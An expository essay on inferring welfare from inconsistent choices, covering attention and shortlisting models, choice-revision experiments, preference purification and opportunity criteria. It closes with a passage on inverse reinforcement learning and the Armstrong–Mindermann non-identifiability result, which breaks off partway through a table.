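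*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) instead assumes that a person has a complete ranking of the options but notices only some of them, and takes the best of those she notices. The theory, called limited attention, requires only that removing an option she had not noticed does not change what she notices. Suppose a booking site shows hotel x only as a suggested upgrade from hotel y, and a traveller ranks x first, y second and z third. When x and y are both available, she takes x. If y is full, she never sees x, so she takes z. If x is full, she takes y. These are the choices in the four-choice example.

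In 2017, Lleras, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay proposed a variant called overwhelming choice, for people who overlook options because there are too many. It assumes that anything a person notices on a large menu, she also notices on any smaller menu that contains it. This excludes the booking site, where the traveller sees x among three hotels but misses it when there are only two. But the variant still allows the same four choices. Suppose she ranks z first, x second and y third, and a large advertisement for y pushes z off her screen. She takes z from {x, z}, but whenever y is available she doesn't see z, so she takes x if it is there and y if it isn't.

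### What a reversal reveals

In the standard theory, a person who takes x when z is available reveals that she prefers x to z. If she overlooks options, her choice may not reveal this, because she may not have seen z. But a change in her choice can still be informative.

In the four-choice example, she takes x from the full menu but switches to z when y is removed. Under limited attention, removing an option she hadn't noticed would not have changed which options she noticed, so she would have made the same choice. She must therefore have noticed y on the full menu, and since she took x, she prefers x to y. Her choices reveal nothing more about her preferences, so z could be first, second or last in her ranking.

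Under overwhelming choice, the same reversal implies instead that she prefers z to x. She took x from the full menu, so she noticed it there and must also have noticed it on {x, z}, yet she took z from that smaller menu.

Rubinstein and Salant show how to infer both criteria of a shortlist when the second ranks the options that survive the first. Adding y to {x, z} changes her choice from z to x. If z had survived the first step, she would have kept z or switched to y, so y must eliminate z. Her choices from the other two pairs then show that the second criterion puts z above x and x above y. An economist who treats the second criterion as her preference concludes that z is best for her. The theory also makes the testable prediction that she will never choose z from a menu that contains y.

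Under limited attention, someone whose choices all fit one ranking reveals no preferences, because she never makes a reversal. She might notice only the option she takes from each menu, in which case any ranking would explain her choices. An economist could avoid this by assuming that she always notices at least two options, so that her choices from pairs reveal her preferences. But then the theory could no longer explain the four choices, because those from pairs form a cycle.

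Masatlioglu and colleagues warn that welfare judgements made without a model of how people choose can mislead. For example, the unambiguous choice relation ranks y above z here, but she may prefer z under either attention theory.

### Choices on Mondays and Fridays

Rubinstein and Salant apply the same approach to the different rankings a person displays in different frames, using a theory of how frames distort her true ranking.

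Suppose someone always sees options a, b and c in alphabetical order. On Mondays she takes c if she can and otherwise a. On Fridays she takes a if she can and otherwise c. The unambiguous choice relation leaves a and c unranked.

Now suppose she is satisficing, an idea Herbert Simon introduced in 1955. She takes the first option that is good enough, and if none is, she goes back and takes the best. Her standard may change from day to day. On Mondays she passes over a and b to take c, so only c is good enough, and it must be better than the other two. When c isn't available, she takes a. Neither a nor b is good enough, so a must be the better of the two, and her true ranking is c, a, b. On Fridays her standard is lower, and she stops at a.

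Her choices could have refuted this theory, and they do refute a similar one, in which the chooser takes the last option if none is good enough. A recruiter may have to do this if the earlier candidates have already found other jobs. Someone who chose this way would take b from {a, b} on Mondays, but she takes a.

Rubinstein and Salant also consider a theory that gives a less definite answer, in which people sometimes swap neighbouring options in their true ranking but never options further apart. If a voter ranks the parties Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and Centre, Right, Left on another, the only true ranking that fits is Centre, Left, Right. But if the person who chooses among a, b and c makes such errors, her true ranking could be c, a, b or a, c, b. Both theories fit her choices, but whether the economist can say that c is better than a depends on which theory is right.

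### Inferring a mistaken belief

An economist is in a stronger position when the mistake is a false belief about something that can be checked. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes mistakes as actions that people would not take if they could fully assess the consequences. One source of such mistakes is the gambler's fallacy, which *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies* (Rabin and Vayanos, 2010) defines as the false belief that random sequences should systematically reverse, so that tails is due after a run of heads.

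Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times. A gambler can bet on heads to win $100 or on tails to win $90, and he bets on tails. After three tails, he chooses $90 on heads over $100 on tails. An economist could conclude that he likes betting on tails after three heads and on heads after three tails. But if he cares only about money, he would accept the smaller prize only if he thought he was more likely to win it. The economist can then infer both that he wants money and that he expects the streak to end. Since the coin is fair, he would do better to take the $100 bet each time.

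Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue more generally that, with suitable extra assumptions, economists can infer both people's preferences and their mistakes from their choices. In this example, the extra assumption is that the gambler cares only about money. If he enjoys betting on a change of luck, he has made no mistake. The assumption is reasonable for coin tosses but less so for insurance, where a person may pay a high premium because she overestimates the risk or because she would find the loss very painful.

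### Twenty-nine explanations of four choices

Even if an economist knows which theory is right, several versions of it may fit the same choices. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, list every version of the three theories that fits the four-choice example. They find 12 versions of shortlisting, 11 of limited attention and 6 of overwhelming choice. The versions of the two attention theories divide as follows.

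| True ranking, best first | Limited attention | Overwhelming choice |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 6 | 0 |
| x, z, y | 3 | 0 |
| z, x, y | 2 | 3 |
| y, z, x | 0 | 2 |
| z, y, x | 0 | 1 |

The first and last rankings are exact opposites. An adviser who accepts the limited-attention model might give her x, while one who accepts the overwhelming-choice model would conclude that x is worse for her than z.

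In all 12 versions of shortlisting, y eliminates z in the first step, and the second criterion ranks z above x. The versions differ in whether x also eliminates y in the first step, and in how the second criterion treats the other pairs. In two versions the second criterion is cyclic. Only one version has two transitive criteria, and its second criterion ranks z first, x second and y third.

That ranking is also the only one that appears under both attention theories. But if limited attention is the right theory, the overlap with other theories is no reason to prefer z, x, y to x, y, z.

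Akgün and Gerasimou narrow the lists by preferring versions that are closer to full rationality. They keep the version of an attention theory in which the person notices more if two versions have the same ranking. If one shortlisting version ranks all the pairs that another ranks and more, they keep the one that ranks more pairs. In the example, this leaves three versions of limited attention and three of overwhelming choice.

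However, the criterion only narrows what she might have noticed. Every ranking in the table survives, because the criterion never compares versions of an attention theory with different rankings. For shortlisting, one version remains if the economist requires both criteria to be transitive. If they need only be free of cycles, three remain, and these differ on whether y is better than x or z.

These theories also don't cover all the possibilities. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) show in *Limited attention and models of choice* that many other models of choice are special cases of limited attention, so choices that fit limited attention may come from quite different procedures.

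### Four dresses and five ponchos

Akgün and Gerasimou also tested the theories on data from two online experiments by Paola Manzini, who recruited participants from a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people chose among four knitted dresses, choosing once from each of the 11 possible menus. In the other, 336 people chose among five ponchos, from the 16 menus with two, four or five ponchos. Participants received a knitting pattern, and some also received yarn in a colour they chose.

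A single ranking explained all the choices of 70 per cent of the participants in the first experiment and 50 per cent in the second. The other 82 people in the first and 167 in the second chose inconsistently. For each theory, the table shows the percentage of these people whose choices it fits perfectly and the percentage of simulated people choosing at random whose choices it fits perfectly.

| | Dresses: people | Dresses: random | Ponchos: people | Ponchos: random |
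|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | 5% | 1% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Limited attention | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Overwhelming choice | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |

Limited attention fits best, but its fit to the poncho choices is not evidence for it, because it would fit any choices from those menus. Akgün and Gerasimou suggest that the reason is the lack of menus with three ponchos. The theory restricts how attention changes when one option is removed, but menus of two and four differ by two options. Without the menus in between, an economist can assume whatever pattern of attention fits the choices.

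The dress experiment is a fairer test. Limited attention fits people's choices there much better than random ones, which is some evidence that inattention matters. But it still fits more than a third of random choosers, so a perfect fit is weak evidence about any one person. Shortlisting fits few people, but it fits random choosers so rarely that those few fits are unlikely to be luck.

Many versions of a model can also fit the same person's choices. For the dresses, people whose choices fitted limited attention fitted an average of 1,932 versions of it, which the selection criterion reduced to 8. For overwhelming choice, the average fell from 664 to 11, and for shortlisting with two transitive criteria, it fell from 24 to 4. For the ponchos, the three averages after selection were 79, 53 and 32.

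By comparison, there was usually only one ranking nearest to a person's choices. For most of these people, a ranking could explain every choice if one or two mistakes were allowed. Most of these approximate fits were also closer than random choice would be likely to produce. Akgün and Gerasimou ask whether such people are better described as following one of the procedures or as maximising utility with some noise, and they don't expect a general answer. The nearest ranking gives more definite advice, but if someone took a dress because she overlooked a better one, that advice may be to choose the worse dress again.

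### Evidence from prices

One response is to collect data beyond choices from menus. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, uses price changes. In his model, every consumer has the same tastes and income, but each ignores products priced above a personal limit. He cites a survey experiment on smartphones in which, for about half of the students, a high price affected which phones they considered.

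Suppose everybody would take a gadget if it were free, nobody buys it at $50, and the share of buyers falls steadily in between. When the price rises from $20 to $30, 40 per cent of people still buy it and lose $10 each. Another 20 per cent stop buying. In the standard model, they stop because the gadget is worth between $20 and $30 to them, so they lose at most $10 each and $5 on average. In Patel's model, they stop because they no longer consider it. Everyone in that model has the same tastes, and some people still buy at prices just below $50, so the gadget is worth at least $50 to everyone. Those who stop buying lose at least $30 each. The average loss across the population is $5 in the standard model and at least $10 in Patel's.

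The price at which the last buyer drops out therefore shows what the product is worth to everybody. This value is exact if some people would consider the product at any price, and otherwise it is a minimum. Economists can infer it from purchases alone, but only by assuming that everyone has the same tastes. Patel proves that when income doesn't affect who buys, his model can explain any purchases that the standard model can. An economist can therefore use price changes to measure the loss within either model, but can't tell from these purchases which model is right.

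### Evidence about attention and the brain

Evidence about what the person noticed would be more useful in the four-choice example, especially evidence of whether she noticed x when she chose z from {x, z}. If she did, she prefers z to x under either attention theory. If she didn't, the theory of overwhelming choice is wrong, because she must have noticed x when she took it from the full menu. Ten versions of limited attention would then remain, and z could still rank first, second or last.

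Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, sets out four conditions under which brain measurements can inform welfare judgements:

1. The measurement must reliably track something in a model of choice. Bursts of activity in dopamine neurons, for example, seem to track how far a reward exceeds what the person expected.
2. The data must be able to separate models that have different implications for welfare, or the economist must acknowledge the models that remain.
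3. The economist must state and defend what counts as welfare.
4. Anyone who uses the evidence for policy must explain how, and deal with problems such as privacy and differences between people.

Models that predict the same choices may predict different brain activity, and measuring that activity can then distinguish between them. In one model of addiction, a person weighs long-run utility against short-run utility, and seeing a cigarette makes them give more weight to the short run. A brain scan might detect that shift more reliably than the smoker could recall it afterwards.

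But the scan would not show that the long-run utility is the one that measures her welfare. Zhu proves that neither choices nor brain data can identify the right standard of welfare. Brain data may also be unnecessary in practice. Zhu points out that the United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, a major intervention against smoking, was justified without brain data.

### Letting people revise their choices

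Another way to find out whether a choice was a mistake is to show the person the conflict and see what she does. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University.

Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked each participant which rules she wanted her choices to follow. The six rules included transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. If she selected a rule, they could later use it to choose a lottery for her, and otherwise she would choose for herself. To check that people weren't just agreeing to everything, they included an opposite version of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Participants selected the standard rules about 85 per cent of the time and the opposite ones about 10 per cent.

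They then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules when making them. Participants broke the rules they had selected 30 per cent of the time and the rules they had not selected 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, each participant saw her conflicts on screen and could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any decision could determine her payment. Of 468 conflicts with the standard rules, participants resolved 47 per cent by changing their lottery choices to fit the rule and 13 per cent by dropping the rule, and left 37 per cent in place. With the opposite rules, they dropped the rule more often (35 per cent) than they changed their lottery choices to fit it (20 per cent).

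The rates behind these averages differed widely between rules. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 78 per cent of conflicts with independence of irrelevant alternatives and 66 per cent of those with transitivity. For the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries, the figure was 34 per cent. In a follow-up with 500 people online, it was 31 per cent for both the axiom and its opposite.

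Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They found that people revised towards the standard rule significantly more than towards its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the second rule. On average, people who broke the standard rule corrected 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule, so the effect is real but much smaller than in the laboratory. Online, 51 per cent of people also selected the opposite rule, which suggests that many didn't fully understand what they were selecting.

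The four choices violate the two rules with the best evidence. This supports the view that at least some choices like these are mistakes by the person's own standards. When she revises a choice, she has all the information she had before and can also see the conflict, so the revised choice is probably a better guide to what she wants. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) uses revised choices in this way to measure how much risk people want to take.

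But a revision is not conclusive evidence of a mistake. People may change a choice to look logical or to please the researcher. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes such experiments as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". The opposite rules help measure this pressure but can't remove it, because participants would also expect the researcher to approve of a sensible rule. In the online follow-up, people who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to drop the independence axiom. Those who scored above average did each about equally often. This is hard to explain if people always change their lottery choices because they understand the rule better.

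Leaving a conflict in place is equally ambiguous. The person may stand by both choices, not understand the conflict, or be too tired to deal with it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck charged people $1 to choose for themselves, they selected more rules and so faced more conflicts. People left 33 per cent of conflicts in place at the first opportunity for each rule and 65 per cent at the last.

Even a sincere revision may not reveal the person's true ranking, because there is usually more than one way to remove a conflict. In the four-choice example, a single change, taking x instead of z from {x, z}, makes all her choices fit the nearest ranking, x, y, z. If she likes z best, she has to make two changes, taking z from {y, z} and from the full menu. Someone who just wants to finish will make the single change, and the economist will record x, y, z as the ranking she endorsed on reflection.

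## Whether a true preference lies behind the choices

Most of the methods so far assume that a person has a true ranking, even if the economist resolves the conflicts in her choices wrongly and fails to find it. Apesteguia and Ballester treat the choices that don't fit the nearest ranking as errors, and Nishimura's transitive core is a cautious guess at a hidden ranking. If a person has no true ranking, an economist who treats her inconsistency as error is looking for something that doesn't exist.

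### Taking the errors out of choice

Hausman uses the term "preference purification" for working out what a person would have preferred without her errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who do this treat people as if each had an inner rational agent with coherent preferences, which psychological errors stop the person from acting on. They object that no psychological theory shows that removing those errors would leave coherent preferences.

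They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. In some retail energy markets, competing companies sell exactly the same product, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff. An economist can rank the tariffs by cost and assume that everyone would rather pay less.

Other cases have no such outside standard. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, so the difference seems irrational. But nothing in the experiment shows whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

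Cass Sunstein and Thaler's best-known example is a cafeteria. Suppose a customer, Joe, takes cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. The director wants to arrange the food so that Joe gets what he truly prefers. She can't find out by watching him, because each arrangement produces a different choice and neither is the error-free one.

Sunstein and Thaler's standard is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise identical to Joe. He knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle how much weight to give health and enjoyment. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. If his reasons favour neither option, he breaks no rule of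 reasoning by following that pull, so his choices, like Joe's, may depend on the arrangement.

If a fully rational person had to rank every pair, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap with an arbitrary preference, from which the director would learn nothing about Joe. Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging. Joe has to eat something, so his taking the cake doesn't show that he ranks it above the fruit.

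Another defence is that the inner agent is slow, reflective thinking, which psychologists call System 2. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect reflective thinking to produce a complete ranking by itself.

Joe may still have a ranking, but an economist can't infer that from his inconsistent choices and needs other evidence for it.

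### Hausman's and Bernheim's replies

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions this critique and separates his view from the behavioural economists'. He treats preferences as evidence about what is good for a person, not as what her good consists of. An economist therefore needs to know only what the person would prefer in particular cases if she weren't mistaken. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman concludes that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, and that an economist can say so without assuming an inner agent.

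Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *'On the Econ within'* by adding to Joe's story. In their version, Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a person can stick too rigidly to his resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror and thinks about his waistline, but he might also have regretted eating the fruit if he had brought too little money for the cake. An economist who counts only the first regret has already decided which of Joe's judgements reflects his true preference. Asking Joe which situation best represents his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

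Hausman is right about a Joe who would rather have the fruit wherever he thinks about it, even when hungry and looking at the cake. His reply therefore supports the claim that some people have a stable preference between some options, but not the much stronger claim that everyone has a complete ranking. According to Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Hausman concedes that the constraints of decision theory, including completeness, are idealisations.

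Bernheim gives up the idea of a true ranking. He thinks that people weigh the many aspects of their experience only when they make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights may change with the context. He still believes that economists can identify some mistakes. A direct judgement concerns an outcome that a person cares about for its own sake, and an indirect judgement concerns what will lead to that outcome. Norma, who chose the wrong box of fruit, made a mistake in her indirect judgement of the boxes but not in her direct judgement of the fruit. Bernheim would correct only indirect judgements, and only when they rest on a misunderstanding. If a person's direct judgements conflict, he leaves the options unranked.

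A misunderstanding isn't always easy to identify. Bernheim and two colleagues asked people to value pairs of identical investments, one described by its final payout and the other by its rate of return. For example, $100 invested at 6 per cent a year for twelve years pays about $201. If someone values "$201 in twelve years" more than "$100 at 6 per cent for twelve years", and tests show that she doesn't understand compound interest, the researchers treat her valuation of the $201 description as correct.

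Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, objects that the payout and the rate are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. Someone with no training in finance may not work out a payout when she sees a rate, so an economist can't assume that she has a false belief about it. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, suggests a way to distinguish the two descriptions. A person who sees only the rate may pay to learn the payout, while a person who sees the payout may pay nothing to learn the rate. This behavior would be good evidence that people care about the payout rather than the rate, which is plausible because they can spend the payout.

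Even if Bernheim is right about investments, his method can't rank cake and fruit for Joe, because neither of Joe's conflicting choices rests on a factual error. Joe knows what cake and fruit are, wherever they are on the counter.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* is another attempt to rescue purification, which it bases on structural rationality. Structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. An economist could then ask what a coherent version of her attitudes would be, without assuming that a hidden agent has already worked it out. But there may be several coherent versions. Reversing any one of the three preferences in the strict cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x makes them consistent, and coherence doesn't favour one reversal over the others.

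Infante and colleagues accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. The doctor's method of deciding may require consistent preferences, so she adjusts the answers to fit. Similarly, a researcher who maps unemployment may have to pick one address for someone with two homes, without claiming that it is the real one. An economist could use the nearest ranking in the same way, but couldn't then claim that the choices it contradicts were mistakes.

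### The last apple

So far we have assumed that the choices are inconsistent. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether they are without considering the person's aims, values or norms.

In Amartya Sen's example, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket (y) or nothing (x), and she politely takes nothing. If the basket had also held a second apple (z), she would have taken y. She chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. A guest who never takes the largest slice of cake also violates it. He chooses a small slice over a medium one, but chooses the medium slice if there is also a large one.

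An economist can remove the inconsistency by describing the options more fully, so that "the last apple" and "an apple when another is left" count as different options. The guest then ranks "an apple when another is left" first, "nothing" second and "the last apple" third.

However, this works for any choices. In the four-choice example, a person chooses from {x, y}, {y, z}, {x, z} and {x, y, z}. There are 24 patterns of choice, and rankings without ties can explain only six of them. If x, y and z each count as a different option on every menu where they appear, there are nine options, each on only one menu. Her cycle disappears, but a ranking can now explain all 24 patterns, so no choices could fail the test.

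To keep the test useful, the economist must limit which differences between options count. Politeness is a good reason to treat the last apple as different from other apples, but being at the front of the counter seems a poor reason to treat a cake as different from an identical one behind it. Setting this limit requires a judgement about what people can reasonably care about, and Samuelson had hoped to do without any knowledge of the consumer's state of mind.

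Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, leave the options unchanged and add a list of the choices that a norm forbids. The test is whether the person chooses the best of the options that the norm allows. For the guest, the list contains only taking y from {x, y}. If the economist writes the list in advance, people can still fail the test. A guest who takes an apple when there are two, but insists on taking nothing when there are three, would fail it.

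If the economist may write the list of norms after seeing the choices, the list can again explain any choices. In the four-choice example, a norm against taking x from {x, z} makes the choices fit the ranking x, y, z. Norms against taking z from {y, z} and from the full menu make them fit z, x, y instead. The same four choices therefore fit both a ranking in which x is better than z and one in which z is better.

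The guest's choice is also a poor guide to what would be good for her. Sen notes that preferences may depend on who does the choosing. If her host hands her the last apple, she hasn't taken it from anyone and may be glad to have it. So she could be better off with the apple even though she chose to go without it.

### Consistent choices can mislead too

Even when a person's choices all fit one ranking, that ranking may not measure her welfare. Rubinstein and Salant describe a man who picks whichever job candidate is on top of the pile, which an observer could discover by reversing the order of the files. They also describe a man who behaves as if to minimise his own happiness. Observing more of his choices would not help, because they would all fit the same ranking, with what makes him least happy at the top. An observer would need another kind of evidence, such as how he feels or what he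 says he wants, to see that something is wrong.

Mistaken beliefs, concern for others and a sense of duty can also make choices a poor guide to welfare. A patient may always refuse a safe and effective drug because he wrongly believes that it is dangerous. A mother may always give her child the larger portion of a meal. If an economist measures her welfare by her choices and adds it to the child's, the benefit of the child's meal is counted twice. A dinner guest may leave the last apple out of duty, even though she would enjoy it as much as any other apple. An economist can try to correct the patient's belief, but the mother and the guest have made no mistake to correct.

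Adaptation to hardship is a harder case. Suppose a woman who never had the chance to go to school turns down free evening classes every year. She knows what the classes offer and is thinking only of herself. But she may have stopped wanting an education because she couldn't have one for most of her life. In that case, giving her what she prefers may leave her worse off than she could be.

Bernheim would defer to a person who understands the consequences of her choice. He regards an analyst's objection to such a choice as only a difference of opinion about what makes a good life. Deference protects people from officials who think they know better, but it also means accepting whatever wants people have formed under hardship. No evidence about their choices could show whether accepting those wants is right.

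### Asking people how they are

Instead of studying choices, an economist could ask people how happy or satisfied they are. This doesn't require a consistent ranking, but the answers also depend on context. Infante and colleagues cite research by David Schkade and Kahneman suggesting that people judging their lives give more weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time.

The wording of the question also matters. Bernheim imagines Norma at a party, where she says she would be happier drinking wine but chooses soda because she has to drive home. Asking only which drink would make her happier omits something she cares about. A broader question about life satisfaction might include it, but her answer would still depend on what she associates with the word "satisfaction".

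People may also use the scale differently. Those who have had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, report being about as happy as other people, yet they are often willing to pay large sums to reverse it. Bernheim thinks they have probably changed what they count as a normal score, and may be reluctant to admit sadness. His pilot surveys with James Andreoni offer some support for this. Very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, though such ratings were common when people described a past time.

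The colostomy example is not decisive, because it assumes that willingness to pay is a better guide to welfare than reported well-being. The patients might be wrong about how much happier a reversal would make them, or might want it for reasons other than happiness. Still, the example shows that people's choices can reveal a loss that doesn't show up in their reports, so reported well-being doesn't solve the problem of adaptation.

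Researchers can also ask people how they feel at many moments, but must then decide how much a bad year now counts against a good one later. Bernheim doubts that he could phrase a question about this trade-off without asking what the person would choose. Researchers can therefore use reported well-being without choice data for a single moment, but to compare whole lives they need either choices or some other way to weigh one period against another.

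### What people would prefer if they knew more

Another option is to measure welfare by what a person would prefer if she had the relevant facts and reasoned well. Thoma (2021) defends a version in which the reasoning starts from her current interests and leaves the fundamental ones unchanged. On this view, the economist doesn't have to claim that she already has the resulting preferences.

Sugden replies that people's sense of their own interests may depend on context as much as their choice of food does. Joe may prefer fruit if he reasons from what matters to him in front of the mirror, but cake if he reasons from what matters to him in the cafeteria.

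This approach still needs choice data, along with evidence about what people believed when they chose. It works well for the patient who is wrong about the drug but doesn't help with the mother, whose preference is already well informed and isn't only about her own good. Partly for this reason, Hausman argues that satisfying even informed and rational preferences is not the same as being well off.

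### Opportunity instead of welfare

Sugden would rather economists stopped trying to measure welfare from preferences. He addresses his advice to individual citizens, not to a planner, and argues that having more opportunities is in their interest even if their preferences aren't stable. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. A larger pension is better than a smaller one, although you can't yet know whether you will want to spend it on a cruise, on care or on a home for stray dogs.

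One set of options is better for a person than another if it contains everything in the other and more. If each set contains something that the other lacks, this criterion doesn't rank them. In a market, one person's options depend on what other people are willing to trade, so Sugden adds a criterion for groups. For any exchange of goods that the members of a group could make among themselves, either the market must allow them to reach the same result, or at least one member must already have a clearly better option. Sugden shows that every competitive equilibrium meets this condition.

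Suppose two economies with different prices open to trade and reach a single competitive equilibrium. Opportunity increases according to the group criterion, but the new prices may leave some people able to afford less than before. Sugden accepts this, and argues in his book that markets cannot be fair.

His criterion uses actual choices only to establish that supply matches demand, so they need not be consistent. But this also limits what an economist can do with it. The cafeteria offers Joe the same food at the same price in either arrangement, so the criterion gives the director no reason to prefer one to the other.

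It also fits badly with cases where people would rather have fewer options. Residents of a small town may wish a new hypermarket had never opened, because they know they won't resist its low prices. Sugden concedes that he says little about such cases in his book, beyond expressing a "perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common they are.

Sugden accepts protection that people would ask for themselves. Most consumers would probably admit that they don't read all the small print in an insurance contract, so they could reasonably want a regulator to make the important clauses prominent. Sunstein supports fuel-economy rules for cars on similar grounds, arguing that buyers pay too little attention to fuel costs. Sugden replies that the buyers themselves must first agree that they pay too little attention. On this approach, a buyer who doesn't agree has no reason to accept the rule, even if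 it would save him money.

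## Inferring human values from behaviour in machine learning

Economists can follow Sugden's advice and stop measuring welfare from preferences, but an engineer building a machine to act for people can't, because the machine needs a goal. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, a number it receives for each action. The reward for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is much harder to write one for scrambling an egg or running a household as its members would like.

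In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, an algorithm infers the reward from what people do. The method applies revealed preference to sequences of actions and has the same difficulties.

### From actions to a reward

The algorithm needs three inputs: a record of the situations, or states, that a person was in and what she did in each; a model of how each action changes the state; and an assumption about how well she chooses. It outputs a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every state.

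The actions available in a state form a menu, but the value of an action also depends on where it leads. A driver may turn into a slow side street because it takes her to the motorway. The algorithm therefore works with Q(a), the immediate reward of action a plus the rewards the agent can expect afterwards if it continues to choose well. Some researchers use economists' tools to infer these rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) applies Afriat's theorem to an agent's observed behaviour.

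Early algorithms assumed that people act optimally. Most researchers now assume "Boltzmann rationality", under which people choose better actions more often but not always. The probability that a person takes action a is

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / (the sum of e^(βQ(b)) over all available actions b).

β measures how reliably she chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best action. If two routes to work are worth 1 and 0 to her, she takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time when β = 1 and 88 per cent when β = 2. Only the product of β and Q affects her choices, so an observer who sees 88 per cent can't tell whether she cares a little about the difference and chooses reliably, or cares more and chooses less reliably.

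Economists arrived at the same formula independently. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) find that the two fields now use similar mathematics, economists mainly to predict the effects of policies and engineers mainly to train machines. In one study, economists estimated Danes' preferences about cars and concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Researchers working with Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function for routes, and report that it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

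The two fields also interpret the randomness differently, which matters for welfare. In the economists' models, the person always takes the best action, and her choices look random only because the observer doesn't see everything she sees. Machine learning researchers often treat the randomness as a failure to maximise. If the driver takes the worse route one day in eight, her choices fit both interpretations. A car that always took the usual route would sometimes frustrate her if she had a reason for the other route, such as an errand, but would help her if she took it by mistake.

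### Many rewards fit a perfect chooser

Even if a person never makes a mistake, many reward functions fit her behaviour. Suppose a woman walks through a park to a café every morning. She may want coffee and find the park the quickest way there, or she may enjoy the park and care little about coffee. She may even care about nothing, since any behaviour is optimal if every action has a reward of 0. An observer could also add a bonus for entering the park and an equal penalty for leaving it without changing the total reward for any walk that starts and ends outside the park.

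Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, changes none of her preferences. More observation can remove much of the rest. If the park closes and she still goes to the café, she probably wants the coffee. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites earlier work showing that if a person always chooses optimally, an observer can resolve such questions by watching her in enough different environments.

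Often several rewards fit the observed behaviour, and the observer can't tell which is the true one. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing algorithms then pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli keep the whole set and, for a given task, choose the answer that minimises the largest possible error over all the rewards in it.

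For the shopper who bought (6, 2) in March and (2, 3) in April, with both multipliers equal to 1, the difference in utility between the two bundles could be anything from 2 to 7. An algorithm that picked one fitting function might return a difference of 2 and be wrong by as much as 5. The robust answer is 4.5, which is wrong by at most 2.5. Lazzati and Metelli call this maximum error of 2.5 the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. The uninformativeness is zero if the task is only to decide which bundle she prefers, because every fitting function ranks (6, 2) higher.

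This method resembles Varian's bounds, but it always produces an answer, even when the data justify very little. Reporting the largest error along with the answer makes up for this. More seriously, the set of rewards depends on an assumption about how the person chooses, for example that she is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or never more than a fixed amount below the best. If the assumption is wrong, her true reward may lie outside the set, and the guarantee no longer holds.

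### The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what behaviour reveals if the observer assumes nothing about how well a person chooses. They describe the person by a reward and a "planner", which is a procedure that turns any reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. They generously suppose that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible state. These four pairs all fit the woman who walks to the café:

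| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| She likes coffee (R) | She does what is best according to her reward |
| She dislikes coffee equally strongly (−R) | She does what is worst according to her reward |
| She cares about nothing (0) | She acts as she does whatever her reward is |
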